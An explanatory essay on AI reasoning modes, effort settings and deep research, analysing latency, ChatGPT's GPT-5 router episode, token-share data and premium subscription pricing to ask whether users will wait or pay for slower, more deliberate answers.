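# Willingness to wait for slower AI answers, and whether it extends to advice to decide later

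## Why some AI answers take longer

AI chatbots answer most questions within seconds. Since late 2024, the companies behind the largest chatbots have also sold slower answers, for which the software does more work before it replies. These take from half a minute to half an hour, depending on the product, and the companies say the extra time makes the answers better. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all now offer a version of this.

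The first question is whether people value the extra deliberation enough to choose it, wait for it and pay for it. The second is whether those who do would also welcome advice to delay their own decisions, such as signing a lease or changing jobs. Decision delay, the time by which a user postpones a choice or action, is separate from the model's response time, since a chatbot can take two seconds to recommend a week's reflection or twenty minutes to produce a report that recommends buying today. Someone may be willing to wait for a better answer without wanting to decide more slowly.

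### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the engineer Lydia Hallie explains that the model generates a reply one token at a time. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process for the next token. A 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the model, and Hallie attributes most of the user's wait to this loop.

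Reading the question takes an AI model much less time than writing the answer. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may cut the wait by about half, while halving the prompt may cut it by only 1 to 5%.

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate working before its answer. The working consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop as the answer. It helps because each token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the model can use the working when it generates the answer. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approaches when one failed.

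Most of this reasoning is hidden from users. OpenAI chose to show o1 users a model-generated summary instead of the raw reasoning. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, each request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens, which the company charges for at the output rate. If a developer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it before writing any visible text, and the developer pays for the reasoning without receiving an answer.

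On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI's o1, which works longer before answering, solved 74% of the problems on average, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Both models are now long out of date. In the same release, OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly when plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale, which means, roughly, that each further gain required multiplying the computation. Human trainers who compared unlabeled answers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

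### Effort settings and pro modes

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much intermediate working the model does on a request. The model receives the chosen level as input along with the question, and its developer has trained it to behave differently at each level. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". An easy question can therefore get a quick answer even at a high setting. In Hallie's illustration, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low.

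In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a model set to higher effort uses some of those tokens to open more files, run more tests and double-check more of its results before it replies to the user. At low effort, it tends to ask the user for missing information instead of looking for it.

OpenAI's guide lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", although not every model supports all of them. It suggests "none" for voice assistants and simple sorting tasks, "medium" for most work, and "xhigh" for long runs, but only when a developer's own tests show a benefit that justifies the delay and cost. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude Fable 5.2 model achieves most of the gain at "high", and that "max" is slower and costs more than "xhigh", often for only a small improvement. So neither company claims that a longer wait always brings a noticeably better answer.

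The effort labels are also a poor measure of how much deliberation someone has asked for. Anthropic calibrates the levels differently for each model, so the same label means different amounts of work on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Users can't judge by the length of the reply either, since effort barely changes it on Fable 5.2.

"Pro" modes use even more computation. OpenAI's pro mode is separate from the effort setting, so developers can turn it on at any effort level the model supports, and they pay for all the additional tokens. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that Deep Think generates many ideas at once, revises or combines them before answering, and also works for longer. In the early o1 results, running more attempts per AIME problem raised the score from the 74% above, with one attempt, to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts and 93% when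 it used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts.

Attempts run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, so 64 attempts can cost 64 times as much as one without taking 64 times as long. Money and waiting time are therefore different measures of deliberation, and a person may be willing to give a lot of one but little of the other. Google also traded quality for speed when it released Deep Think. The version that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took hours over its problems, while the faster version released to subscribers reached bronze level in Google's own tests.

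### Deep research

Deep research is a mode in which the model searches and reads many sources over several minutes or longer and returns a report. Google launched the first version in Gemini in December 2024. Citron (2024) describes the process in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. The user enters a question, and Gemini drafts a research plan that the user can revise or approve. Gemini then searches the web, reads what it finds, and searches again based on what it has read. It repeats this for a few minutes, then writes a report with links to its sources.

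OpenAI's version followed in February 2025 and took longer, from 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI reported in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the model's success rate in a test on expert-level tasks rose as it made more searches and other tool calls. The company also warned that reports could contain invented facts and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

When waits are this long, what the user does during them starts to matter. In a background wait, the user does something else and returns when the answer is ready. In an attended wait, the user stays with the task and can do little else. ChatGPT's deep research allows both. OpenAI told users that they could step away and that ChatGPT would notify them when the report was ready. Since February 2026, users have also been able to follow a run live and interrupt it with new instructions.

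### Where the time goes

Model latency is the time between a user's request and the finished answer. It breaks down as follows:

**model latency = queueing time + time to first processing + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed + time spent on tools**

Queueing time is how long the request waits for a free machine. Time to first processing covers reading the prompt and starting to generate the first token. Output speed is the number of tokens the model generates per second, and tools are things like web searches and running code. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for companies that run OpenAI's models on its servers, uses a similar but shorter formula, which adds the time until the first token returns to the average gap between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. When attempts run in parallel, only the longest chain of tokens counts toward the wait.

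At an output speed of 50 tokens a second, and ignoring the other terms, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. If the model generates 20,000 tokens in all, the wait is 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. Generating more tokens also costs more. At the standard rate in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $50 per million output tokens, 500 tokens cost 2.5 cents and 20,000 cost $1. GPT-6 Astra can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which would take about 43 minutes at the same speed.

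The two cases also differ in how soon the reader sees any text. Chatbots normally display text as the model generates it, so a plain 500-token answer starts to appear almost at once. If the 20,000 tokens consist of 19,500 tokens of hidden working and a 500-token answer, the first word of the answer appears after 390 seconds and the rest follows in ten. The delay between a request and the first visible piece of the answer is called the time to first token. To shorten it, OpenAI suggests that developers have the model write a short preamble before the deeper work.

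A long wait does not prove that the model worked hard. Each row below adds up to 40 seconds:

| Source of the delay | Tokens generated | Output speed | Time in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More work | 2,000 | 50 per second | none |
| A slower machine | 500 | 12.5 per second | none |
| A queue | 500 | 50 per second | 30 seconds |

Speed depends mainly on the size of the model, according to OpenAI's latency guide. It also depends on the hardware and how heavily the company loads it. Companies sell some models at more than one speed, for different prices. Queues form when many people ask at once. Short requests can get stuck behind long ones when both share a machine, as Microsoft points out, so one customer's long request may delay another customer's quick answer. Time spent on tools belongs with the first row if the model is running extra searches, and with the others if a website is slow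 to respond.

Engineers can tell these cases apart because they can see the token counts. Microsoft advises them always to read a response time alongside the token count, because five seconds for 2,000 tokens is a very different result from five seconds for 50. Users usually don't have this figure. Only extra work gives any reason to expect a better answer, so a customer who waits through a slow service may just be tolerating the delay. Waiting counts as demand for deliberation only if the customer knows, or at least believes, that the time is going into the answer.

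### From o1 to the slider

The main products arrived in this order:

- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview.
- **December 2024:** Google adds Deep Research to Gemini. OpenAI adds o1 pro mode to ChatGPT, with a progress bar and a notification for users who switch to another conversation, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* explains.
- **February 2025:** OpenAI adds deep research to ChatGPT.
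- **August 2025:** Google adds Deep Think to the Gemini app.
- **April 2026:** Google announces Deep Research Max, an agent for long research runs, in a post by Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*.
- **May 2026:** Google begins to offer a choice of "standard" and "extended" thinking in the Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *You can now give Gemini 'Extended' thinking time to answer your query* (2026).
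- **August 2026:** OpenAI gives paying ChatGPT users an effort slider and announces a Think button for free users.

In 2024, a subscriber who wanted o1 pro mode had to pick it from a menu of models. Since August 2026, users have instead had a slider that runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, as Android Authority reported. OpenAI explained in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model now produced both the instant answers and the more deliberate ones, so moving up should feel like giving the same model more time. It recommended the higher positions for planning, research, writing, coding and "decisions that need more thought". The model does this extra thinking, and a user who moves the slider up for a decision may still act as soon as the answer arrives.

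OpenAI has since shortened the wait and shown users more during it. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that from October 7 GPT-6 could start answering while it was still working or using tools, and add findings as they came in. On October 16 the company made GPT-6 Pro faster and let it split a task among several agents running in parallel, with their progress shown in the conversation.

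## Who chooses the slower mode

Every ChatGPT plan for individuals, including the free one, now has some way to ask for a slower answer, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that a billion people used ChatGPT each week. But people never use many of the features available to them, so access mostly reflects what a company has decided to supply.

Some people get the slower mode by default. If they put up with it, that shows tolerance at most, since they may not know that a faster answer was available. Choosing the mode is better evidence of a preference, although a first try can be curiosity, and a low rate of use can mean that few people open the menu where the option is listed. Choosing it again is stronger evidence, because someone who has already waited for an answer and read it knows what they get by waiting. The best public figures for ChatGPT don't separate defaults from choices, and there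 is very little data on repeat use.

### The figures from August 2025

The most useful numbers come from a post that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote within days of the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer, quoted it on a personal weblog. Altman reported that the percentage of users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

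Before GPT-5, users generally had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, so the earlier numbers roughly measure choice. Willison took them to show how few people had used that menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning. Even among paying ChatGPT users, 93% did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

It doesn't follow that 93 in 100 preferred the faster answer, since people can't choose a mode they have never heard of. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, most users don't know that ChatGPT contains models with different abilities, and many of those who do know can't tell which model suits which question. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that Altman called the old menu a "very confusing mess".

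Daily figures also understate how many people occasionally use a reasoning model. Suppose 1,000 people open ChatGPT every day, and 70 of them use a reasoning model once a week, on days spread evenly through the week. About ten will use one on any given day, so the daily share is 1%, although 7% of the group chose the slower mode that week. Daily figures can also overstate how much people use the slower mode, because the post Willison quoted gives shares of users, not messages. Someone who sends only one of 30 messages that day to a reasoning model counts the same as someone who uses nothing else.

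The later figures, 7% of free users and 24% of Plus users, include people whom GPT-5's router sent to a reasoning model. The router is software that decides whether a request goes to a fast model or a reasoning model. If people who had picked reasoning models before GPT-5 kept doing so at the same rate, they would make up less than one in seven of the free users counted and 7 in 24, or 29%, of the Plus users counted. The rest would be new to reasoning models. Some of them may have chosen one themselves, perhaps to try the new release, and the quoted figures don't separate them from users the router sent there. But a rise of more than sevenfold among free users within days seems much more likely to reflect a change in the software than a change in users' preferences.

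Usage limits also complicate the Plus figure. OpenAI at first sharply reduced the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make, then raised it to 3,000 messages a week after complaints, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. Few people would reach the higher limit, which is more than 400 messages a day, but the lower one may well have held some subscribers back. It is unclear which limit applied on the days Altman counted.

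Even with the router running, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus users did not use a reasoning model on a given day. So the router either classified most everyday questions as not needing one or was set to use reasoning sparingly.

### What the router did

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models. According to Goldman, OpenAI's technical documentation listed a main model, a smaller and faster version of it, two "thinking" models, and a "thinking-pro" version. A router analyzed each question and picked among the faster and slower models. A free user who knew nothing about reasoning models could type in a hard problem and get a slow answer without asking for one.

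Many users disliked the arrangement, for different reasons. Goldman reports that users complained about losing control and about the disappearance of older models they had grown attached to. The Decoder reports that some users also suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models, so that they got the full reasoning model less often than they should. Those users wanted more deliberation than the router gave them.

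OpenAI responded within days. It brought back GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed faulty routing. It also added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking, so users could override the router for a faster or slower mode. In September 2025 it let users who had selected Thinking control how long the model thinks.

For a while, OpenAI also used the router for safety. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which messages on sensitive and emotional topics could go to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics, in the middle of a conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). On October 3, OpenAI said that its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, and that ChatGPT would instead send messages showing those signs to Instant so that help came sooner.

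On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs about $5 a month. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a tools menu. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it did this "to maximize choice". Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

WIRED reported a different reason. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, one unnamed source familiar with the situation said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

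### Why people may have stayed away

The claim about daily active users rests on one person's account, and The Decoder's summary does not give the size of the drop. Even a small drop could have worried OpenAI. If 7% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, and one in ten of them stayed away the next day because of it, the daily count would fall by 0.7%, or 700,000 people for every 100 million, even though the other nine in ten came back as usual. The count can also fall for a good reason, since someone who gets a complete answer one day may have nothing left to ask the next.

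If the drop was real, the wait is the most obvious explanation, and some of OpenAI's other decisions support it. Before removing the router, the company had added an "Answer now" button that stops the model's reasoning and produces an immediate reply. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses, and on February 3 it shortened Standard again after more tests. By then, free users got this mode only if they selected it, while on paid plans it could also start automatically. So at least some of the people who wanted a quicker reply had asked for a reasoning model. OpenAI didn't explain in its release notes how it measured the preference or how strong it was.

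The January change also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4. The company evidently thought people who asked for the longer wait should get it.

Cost also explains some of these facts. Free users pay nothing for the extra tokens that reasoning takes. OpenAI removed the router for the users who brought in the least money and kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers for another nine months. That is consistent with trying to save money, but also with free users asking simpler questions and having less patience. The shorter thinking times in January also saved money.

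Some people may have left because the router chose badly. A router can make users wait unnecessarily by sending an easy question to a slow model, or give them a quick but poor answer by sending a hard question to a weak one. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who has studied routing, told Goldman that making it work well is far from trivial, and suspected, without being able to confirm it, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other in small ways. OpenAI's remark that the router might return once the technology improved fits this explanation better than a settled dislike of waiting.

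Tone may have mattered as well. Some of the users who protested in August 2025 had treated their favorite model as a therapist, friend or romantic partner. Routing worked message by message, according to Turley's announcement, so the manner of the replies could change partway through a conversation. OpenAI said it wanted more effort on the August 2026 slider to feel like more time from the same model, which suggests that more effort used to feel like a different model. Users who disliked the reasoning model's manner would have disliked it however fast the model answered.

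Of these explanations, waiting has the most support. The source named it directly, and the January cuts reduced how long a single model worked, so tone and bad routing are less likely to explain them. But all four could have contributed, and no public evidence shows how much each did.

Most users in this episode never chose between speed and smarter answers, because the router chose for them, question by question. The Decoder therefore went too far in taking the episode as evidence that users prefer speed, and in arguing that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. The slower answer is also not always noticeably smarter. OpenAI's own trainers did not prefer its first reasoning model on some natural-language tasks, and many everyday chats involve such tasks. Users might still accept a wait for a tax question even if they resent an unrequested one for a recipe.

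Neither the release notes nor The Decoder's article gives the share of free users who used reasoning models each day in early 2026. That figure would make the size of the default's effect much clearer. A return to 1% would mean that the router caused nearly all of the rise in August 2025. A share that stayed at 4% or 5% would mean that many people had tried reasoning models through the router, liked them, and then chosen them on their own.

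Several of OpenAI's later changes to its defaults have favored speed. In April 2026 it introduced Fast answers, a feature that is on by default and replies more quickly to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. In September 2026 the company ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for safety purposes, and this time gave no reason.

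### Why more than half of tokens is not more than half of people

A study from the same month as the router's removal seems to show much stronger demand. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different companies. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that reasoning models' share of tokens rose from negligible at the start of 2025 to more than half by late in the year. They concluded that these models were becoming the default for real work, and that the share of tokens was a leading indicator of how users want to interact with AI.

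OpenRouter requests are in one respect better evidence of choice than anything from ChatGPT, because each goes to a model that the customer selected. But the customer is often a developer, who may select one model for an app that thousands of other people use without choosing the model themselves.

The bigger problem is that tokens measure how much text a model handles, and a small number of people can account for most of that text. The table below gives two invented examples, both with 100 people who each send one request.

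| Example | Model used | People | Tokens per request | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More working | Fast | 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| More working | Reasoning | 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| Longer prompts | Fast | 95 | 1,000 | 95,000 | 48% |
| Longer prompts | Reasoning | 5 | 20,500 | 102,500 | 52% |

In the first example, everyone sends a 500-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer, but the reasoning model also writes 8,000 tokens of working. The tenth of people who use it therefore account for half of the tokens. In the second, five programmers each send 20,000 tokens of code to a reasoning model and get 500 tokens back. They are 5% of the people but account for 52% of the tokens, even though the model wrote no more for each of them than the fast model wrote for each of the others.

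The second example is closer to what happens on OpenRouter. The average request there had grown to more than 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 tokens of output, so customers sent in roughly 94% of the text. Programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by the end of the period, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens of input. All of this text counts toward the reasoning models' share if it goes to a reasoning model, however briefly the model works on it. Single customers can also move the totals. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a May spike in tool use largely to one sizable account.

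The gap between tokens and people may be smaller than in these examples. The token share could even understate the number of people using reasoning models if programmers sent their longest prompts to fast models. That is unlikely, because the reasoning model with the most traffic in the study, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, was a programming model.

Its name suggests speed, as do those of two other models in the top group, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, so developers who chose a reasoning model were not necessarily choosing to wait. Many of the strongest new models of 2025 could reason, and a developer who just wanted the best one available was likely to end up with a reasoning model. Aubakirova and colleagues say that new releases pushed the share up, along with demand for models that can follow many steps and use tools.

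Developers also use models differently from people who chat. A programmer may hand over a task and do something else until it finishes, and nobody waits for a program that calls a model overnight. So reasoning models could account for most of the text on a platform full of programmers even though only 7% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a given day.

The study's closest measure of return visits is its retention analysis, which follows groups of customers over time. Some early users of a model stayed with it far longer than people who arrived later, which the study attributes to a close fit between their needs and the model's abilities. But the analysis compares models and arrival dates, and customers may stay for the price, the quality or the speed. It therefore can't show whether people who have waited for an answer are willing to wait again.

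### The slider and the Think button

Since August 2026, the slider and the Think button have made users' choices easier to observe and removed several difficulties with the 2025 figures. Moving the slider up mostly keeps the same model, so someone who does it is less likely to be choosing a different personality. Free users got unlimited text chats at the same time, subject to abuse limits, so they are less likely to avoid the button to save their allowance. OpenAI retired automatic switching in September, so a Plus subscriber who gets a slower answer in an ordinary chat has almost always asked for it, apart from the safety exception.

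The Think button also makes the slower mode easier to find. In March 2026, a free user who wanted a reasoning model had to open a menu behind a plus sign. That user got GPT-5.4 mini, which paying customers received only as a fallback after reaching their limit. The Think button is visible and gives the user's regular model more time. But at launch, OpenAI described it in the release notes as available on the web, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT only on a phone.

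Pressing the button would still be ambiguous evidence of patience. A picture in OpenAI's announcement shows the button with a dialog headed "Get smarter answers", which offers a choice between upgrading to Plus and turning on deeper reasoning. A person who accepts wants a better answer and may not have thought about the wait. To find out whether people found the wait acceptable, OpenAI would need to know how many pressed the button again for their next hard question and how many gave up before the answer arrived.

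The slider has a different weakness, because ChatGPT keeps a default model for each user. A subscriber who sets it to High and forgets about it would get slow answers for weeks from one decision. In June 2026, OpenAI added a phone shortcut that lets paying users pick another model for a single message by long-pressing the send button. Of all the actions ChatGPT records, using this shortcut is probably the closest to a deliberate choice to wait, because the user has decided that this particular question is worth the time.

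OpenAI has the data to answer these questions but has not included any of it in its announcement of the controls or in its release notes through the end of November 2026. The closest it came was in June, two months before the slider, when it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, which was also the default, was its most-used model in ChatGPT.

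## What premium subscriptions show about paying for deliberation

Moving a slider takes little effort, so paying a monthly fee is stronger evidence of what people value. In December 2024 OpenAI began charging $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, whose main new feature was a slower mode. This is the closest a large AI company has come to setting a price on extra thinking for ordinary customers.

### The $200 plan

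ChatGPT Pro cost ten times as much as Plus (Fortune, 2024). Pro added o1 pro mode, which OpenAI said "thinks longer for the most reliable responses". The company aimed the plan at researchers, engineers and others who used such models every day.

OpenAI measured reliability by running each question four times and counting it as solved only if the model was right every time. This is a much stricter test than average accuracy. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each attempt at any question would pass on only 41% of questions, while one that always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong would pass on 80%. Both have the same average accuracy, but users of the second can learn which questions to trust it with.

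The Decoder reported that pro mode beat both o1 and the earlier o1-preview on this test. OpenAI said outside experts had found pro mode's answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and case law analysis.

The gains in ordinary accuracy were uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, pro mode scored 79 and o1-preview 74, according to the technology site Beebom. On the AIME, pro mode scored 86 and o1-preview 50, according to beecom.pages.dev's *Openai Introduces Chatgpt Pro With O1 Pro Mode At 200 Month*, which appears to be a copy of Beebom's article. But o1 without pro mode averaged 74% on the AIME in OpenAI's September results. If the two sets of AIME results are comparable, about two-thirds of the 36-point gap came from the better model and one-third from the longer thinking.

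People who pay for a pro mode in ChatGPT today get GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* recommends it for difficult tasks and longer-running workflows. Unlike o1 pro mode, it runs on a different model from the less deliberate settings. Pro uses GPT-6 Astra, while the settings from Instant to Extra High use GPT-6 Sol.

### What else the money buys

Even in 2024, the subscription included much more than pro mode. Subscribers also got unlimited use of o1 and GPT-4o, as well as OpenAI's voice feature. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT Pro* lists 500 priority videos a month from the video generator Sora, compared with 50 at lower resolution on Plus. San Diego State University's *Comparison of ChatGPT Plans*, a guide for its staff and students, lists "fastest responses" and exclusive access to o1 pro mode among the benefits of Pro. The $200 subscription therefore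 included both OpenAI's slowest answers and, for other questions, its fastest.

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro models, deep research, image creation, memory and file uploads as features of the current plans. The plans also include Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which shares a usage allowance with ChatGPT Work, a tool that carries out longer projects on its own.

This makes it hard to work out anyone's willingness to pay for deliberation, meaning the most they would give up for it in money or time. A subscription shows only that the whole package was worth at least its price to the buyer. In 2024, upgrading from Plus to Pro cost an extra $180 a month. One person might have valued the higher limits at $160, the videos at $20 and pro mode at nothing. Another might have valued pro mode at $180 and the rest at nothing. Both would have subscribed and brought OpenAI the same revenue.

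The number of Pro subscribers could understate demand for slower answers as well as overstate it. Someone who would have paid $50 a month for pro mode, but had no use for anything else in the package, would have stayed on Plus.

Subscriber data might narrow this down, but little is public. OpenAI's help page on the plans gives neither the number of Pro subscribers nor the share who renew. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the nearest figure, reporting that more than 35 million people build with Work and Codex each week, about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But Plus and Business customers can also use those tools, and many of the tasks run while nobody is watching. A survey of why people subscribe would help, though people may not know how much of their satisfaction comes from longer thinking and how much from a better model. Renewal rates would be more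 useful if OpenAI split them by how often subscribers had used pro mode.

### Isolating the price of thinking

A clean test would keep the model and the allowance the same and change only the reasoning effort. OpenAI could show subscribers the expected wait and offer them a higher setting for single questions at a randomly chosen price, perhaps 10 cents, 50 cents or $2. The share who accepted at each price would show how much subscribers valued the slower answer.

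Researchers could offer a second group the same high-effort answer with almost no wait. If people would pay $1 on average for the better answer at once but only 70 cents for it after five minutes, the wait lowers its value to them by 30 cents. Comparing the groups would separate how much people value a better answer from how much they mind waiting, which a subscription price can't do.

None of the steps between ChatGPT's paid plans comes close to this. The table shows what changes at each step and with two moves on the slider.

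| Step up | What changes |
|---|---|
| Medium to Extra High | More thinking by the same model, GPT-6 Sol |
| Extra High to Pro | A different model, GPT-6 Astra |
| Plus to Pro 100 | Access to GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chats, and more usage |
| Pro 100 to Pro 200 | More usage, and very fast output from one model in Codex |
| Pro 200 to Pro 500 | More usage, and very fast output from more models |

Only the first row isolates thinking, and it has no separate price on a personal plan. OpenAI charges most individuals extra for the second, which also changes the model, and that change could easily matter more than the extra time. In its guide to managing Astra usage, OpenAI tells subscribers that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort. A person who moves from Extra High to Pro and gets a better answer can't tell whether the new model or the extra time improved it.

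Some large companies face something close to a clean test of paying for deliberation. On enterprise contracts that charge by the token, GPT-6 Sol costs the same per token at Medium, High and Extra High, according to OpenAI's rate card. Raising the effort changes the bill only by changing how many tokens the model uses, so the extra charge for running a question at Extra High pays almost entirely for deliberation. But the employee who picks the setting and waits for the answer usually doesn't pay the bill. To learn about willingness to pay, a researcher would have to find a company that bills the team that chooses the setting.

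### Why OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan

By 2026, OpenAI described its two Pro plans mainly by how much use they allowed. The $100 plan had five times the limits of Plus and the $200 plan had 20 times, according to the description quoted in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*. OpenAI recommended the $200 plan for running demanding work continuously, "even across parallel projects".

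OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan on September 10, 2026, a week after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI product executive, called demand for Astra "unprecedented" and said this plan put the most strain on the company's systems. Existing subscribers kept their accounts.

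While the $200 plan was paused, newcomers could still buy the $100 plan, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*. OpenAI's help page had described both plans as giving access to its most capable Pro model, so the pause mostly took away the larger allowance. The episode therefore doesn't prove that people were eager to pay for slow, careful answers, since anyone who just wanted ChatGPT to think longer about a hard question could have paid half as much.

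Astra's best-known feature was computer use, which lets the model fill in forms and navigate websites as a person would. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it did this at "superhuman speed", so OpenAI wasn't presenting Astra as slow either. Much of the demand was evidently for new abilities. Some subscribers may also have wanted Astra's deeper reasoning, but we can't tell how many from the pause.

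OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for its $20 Plus plan in November 2023 after a surge in use, according to Osmonbekov. It had not yet sold any reasoning model. Demand for either quick or slow answers can exhaust a company's capacity.

A flat monthly fee also encourages heavy use, because another long task costs subscribers nothing extra until they reach a limit. They may run tasks they wouldn't pay for individually, so heavy use of a $200 plan doesn't show that each slow answer was worth much to them.

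### From one plan to three

OpenAI reopened the $200 plan on September 30 and added a $500 plan, Pro 500. The new plan's main attraction was Ultrafast, a speed tier (a price level that changes how soon the same model's output arrives). In the launch version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only Pro 500 included Ultrafast. OpenAI has since extended it to Pro 200, but only for the GPT-6.2 Sol model in Codex. In less than two years, OpenAI's top plan went from being sold on slower answers to being sold on faster ones, although Pro 500 still includes GPT-6 Pro and has the largest allowance.

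The dispute that followed was about the size of the allowance. New Pro 200 subscribers got about half the previous usage, measured at OpenAI's developer prices, and existing subscribers were due for the same cut at the end of October. OpenAI argued that each dollar of usage went further because its newer models were cheaper to run, but subscribers still objected. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that the company canceled the cut on October 29 and doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500.

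When OpenAI doubled some limits, Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers kept their existing weekly limits on GPT-6 Pro messages in ordinary chats, and only Pro 200 subscribers with the lower limit got an increase. The company responded to the complaints mainly by adding capacity for coding and long projects. It presumably knew what subscribers were running short of, which seems to have been agent use more than slow answers to single questions. Capacity may also have influenced the decision, since GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra.

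Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also sold their slow modes inside larger packages. Google launched AI Ultra in May 2025 at $249.99 a month and later added Deep Think. Subscribers also got video generation, 30 terabytes of storage and YouTube Premium, so some may never have used Deep Think. xAI launched SuperGrok Heavy in July 2025 at $300 a month. Its main feature was Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same question and then compares their results. The ordinary Grok 4 came with a $30 plan. SuperGrok Heavy was closer to the original ChatGPT Pro than AI Ultra was, because much of the extra $270 went toward more computation by the same model. But the plan also included higher limits and early access to new features, and running agents in parallel adds more to the cost than to the wait.

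### Allowances as a second price

Subscribers who choose higher effort for longer thinking can also use up more of the allowance that Work and Codex share, according to OpenAI's guide to Astra. The guide recommends lower effort to people who want a faster response or want their allowance to last.

Extra thinking then uses up allowance that the subscriber could have used for other tasks. If a task uses one unit at medium effort and three at high, choosing high effort means giving up two other medium-effort tasks. A subscriber who never gets near the limit gives up nothing. One who keeps choosing high effort while running low therefore gives better evidence of valuing it than one with plenty to spare.

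OpenAI doesn't publish a rate for each effort level, but it estimates that in a five-hour period, a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra from a computer, or 350 to 3,000 to the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. One Astra message therefore uses about as much of the allowance as 70 Luna messages. The range for each model is wide because tasks and settings, including reasoning effort, differ.

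In Business workspaces, people can use this allowance without choosing to. ChatGPT may add reasoning automatically while Instant is selected, and this can count against the allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Users can change this in their settings. Business plans limit GPT-6 Pro, the slowest mode, more tightly. A Standard seat includes 15 Pro messages a month, or about one every two days. How people used those messages would show which questions they thought deserved the most thought, though it wouldn't separate the appeal of Astra from that of longer thinking.

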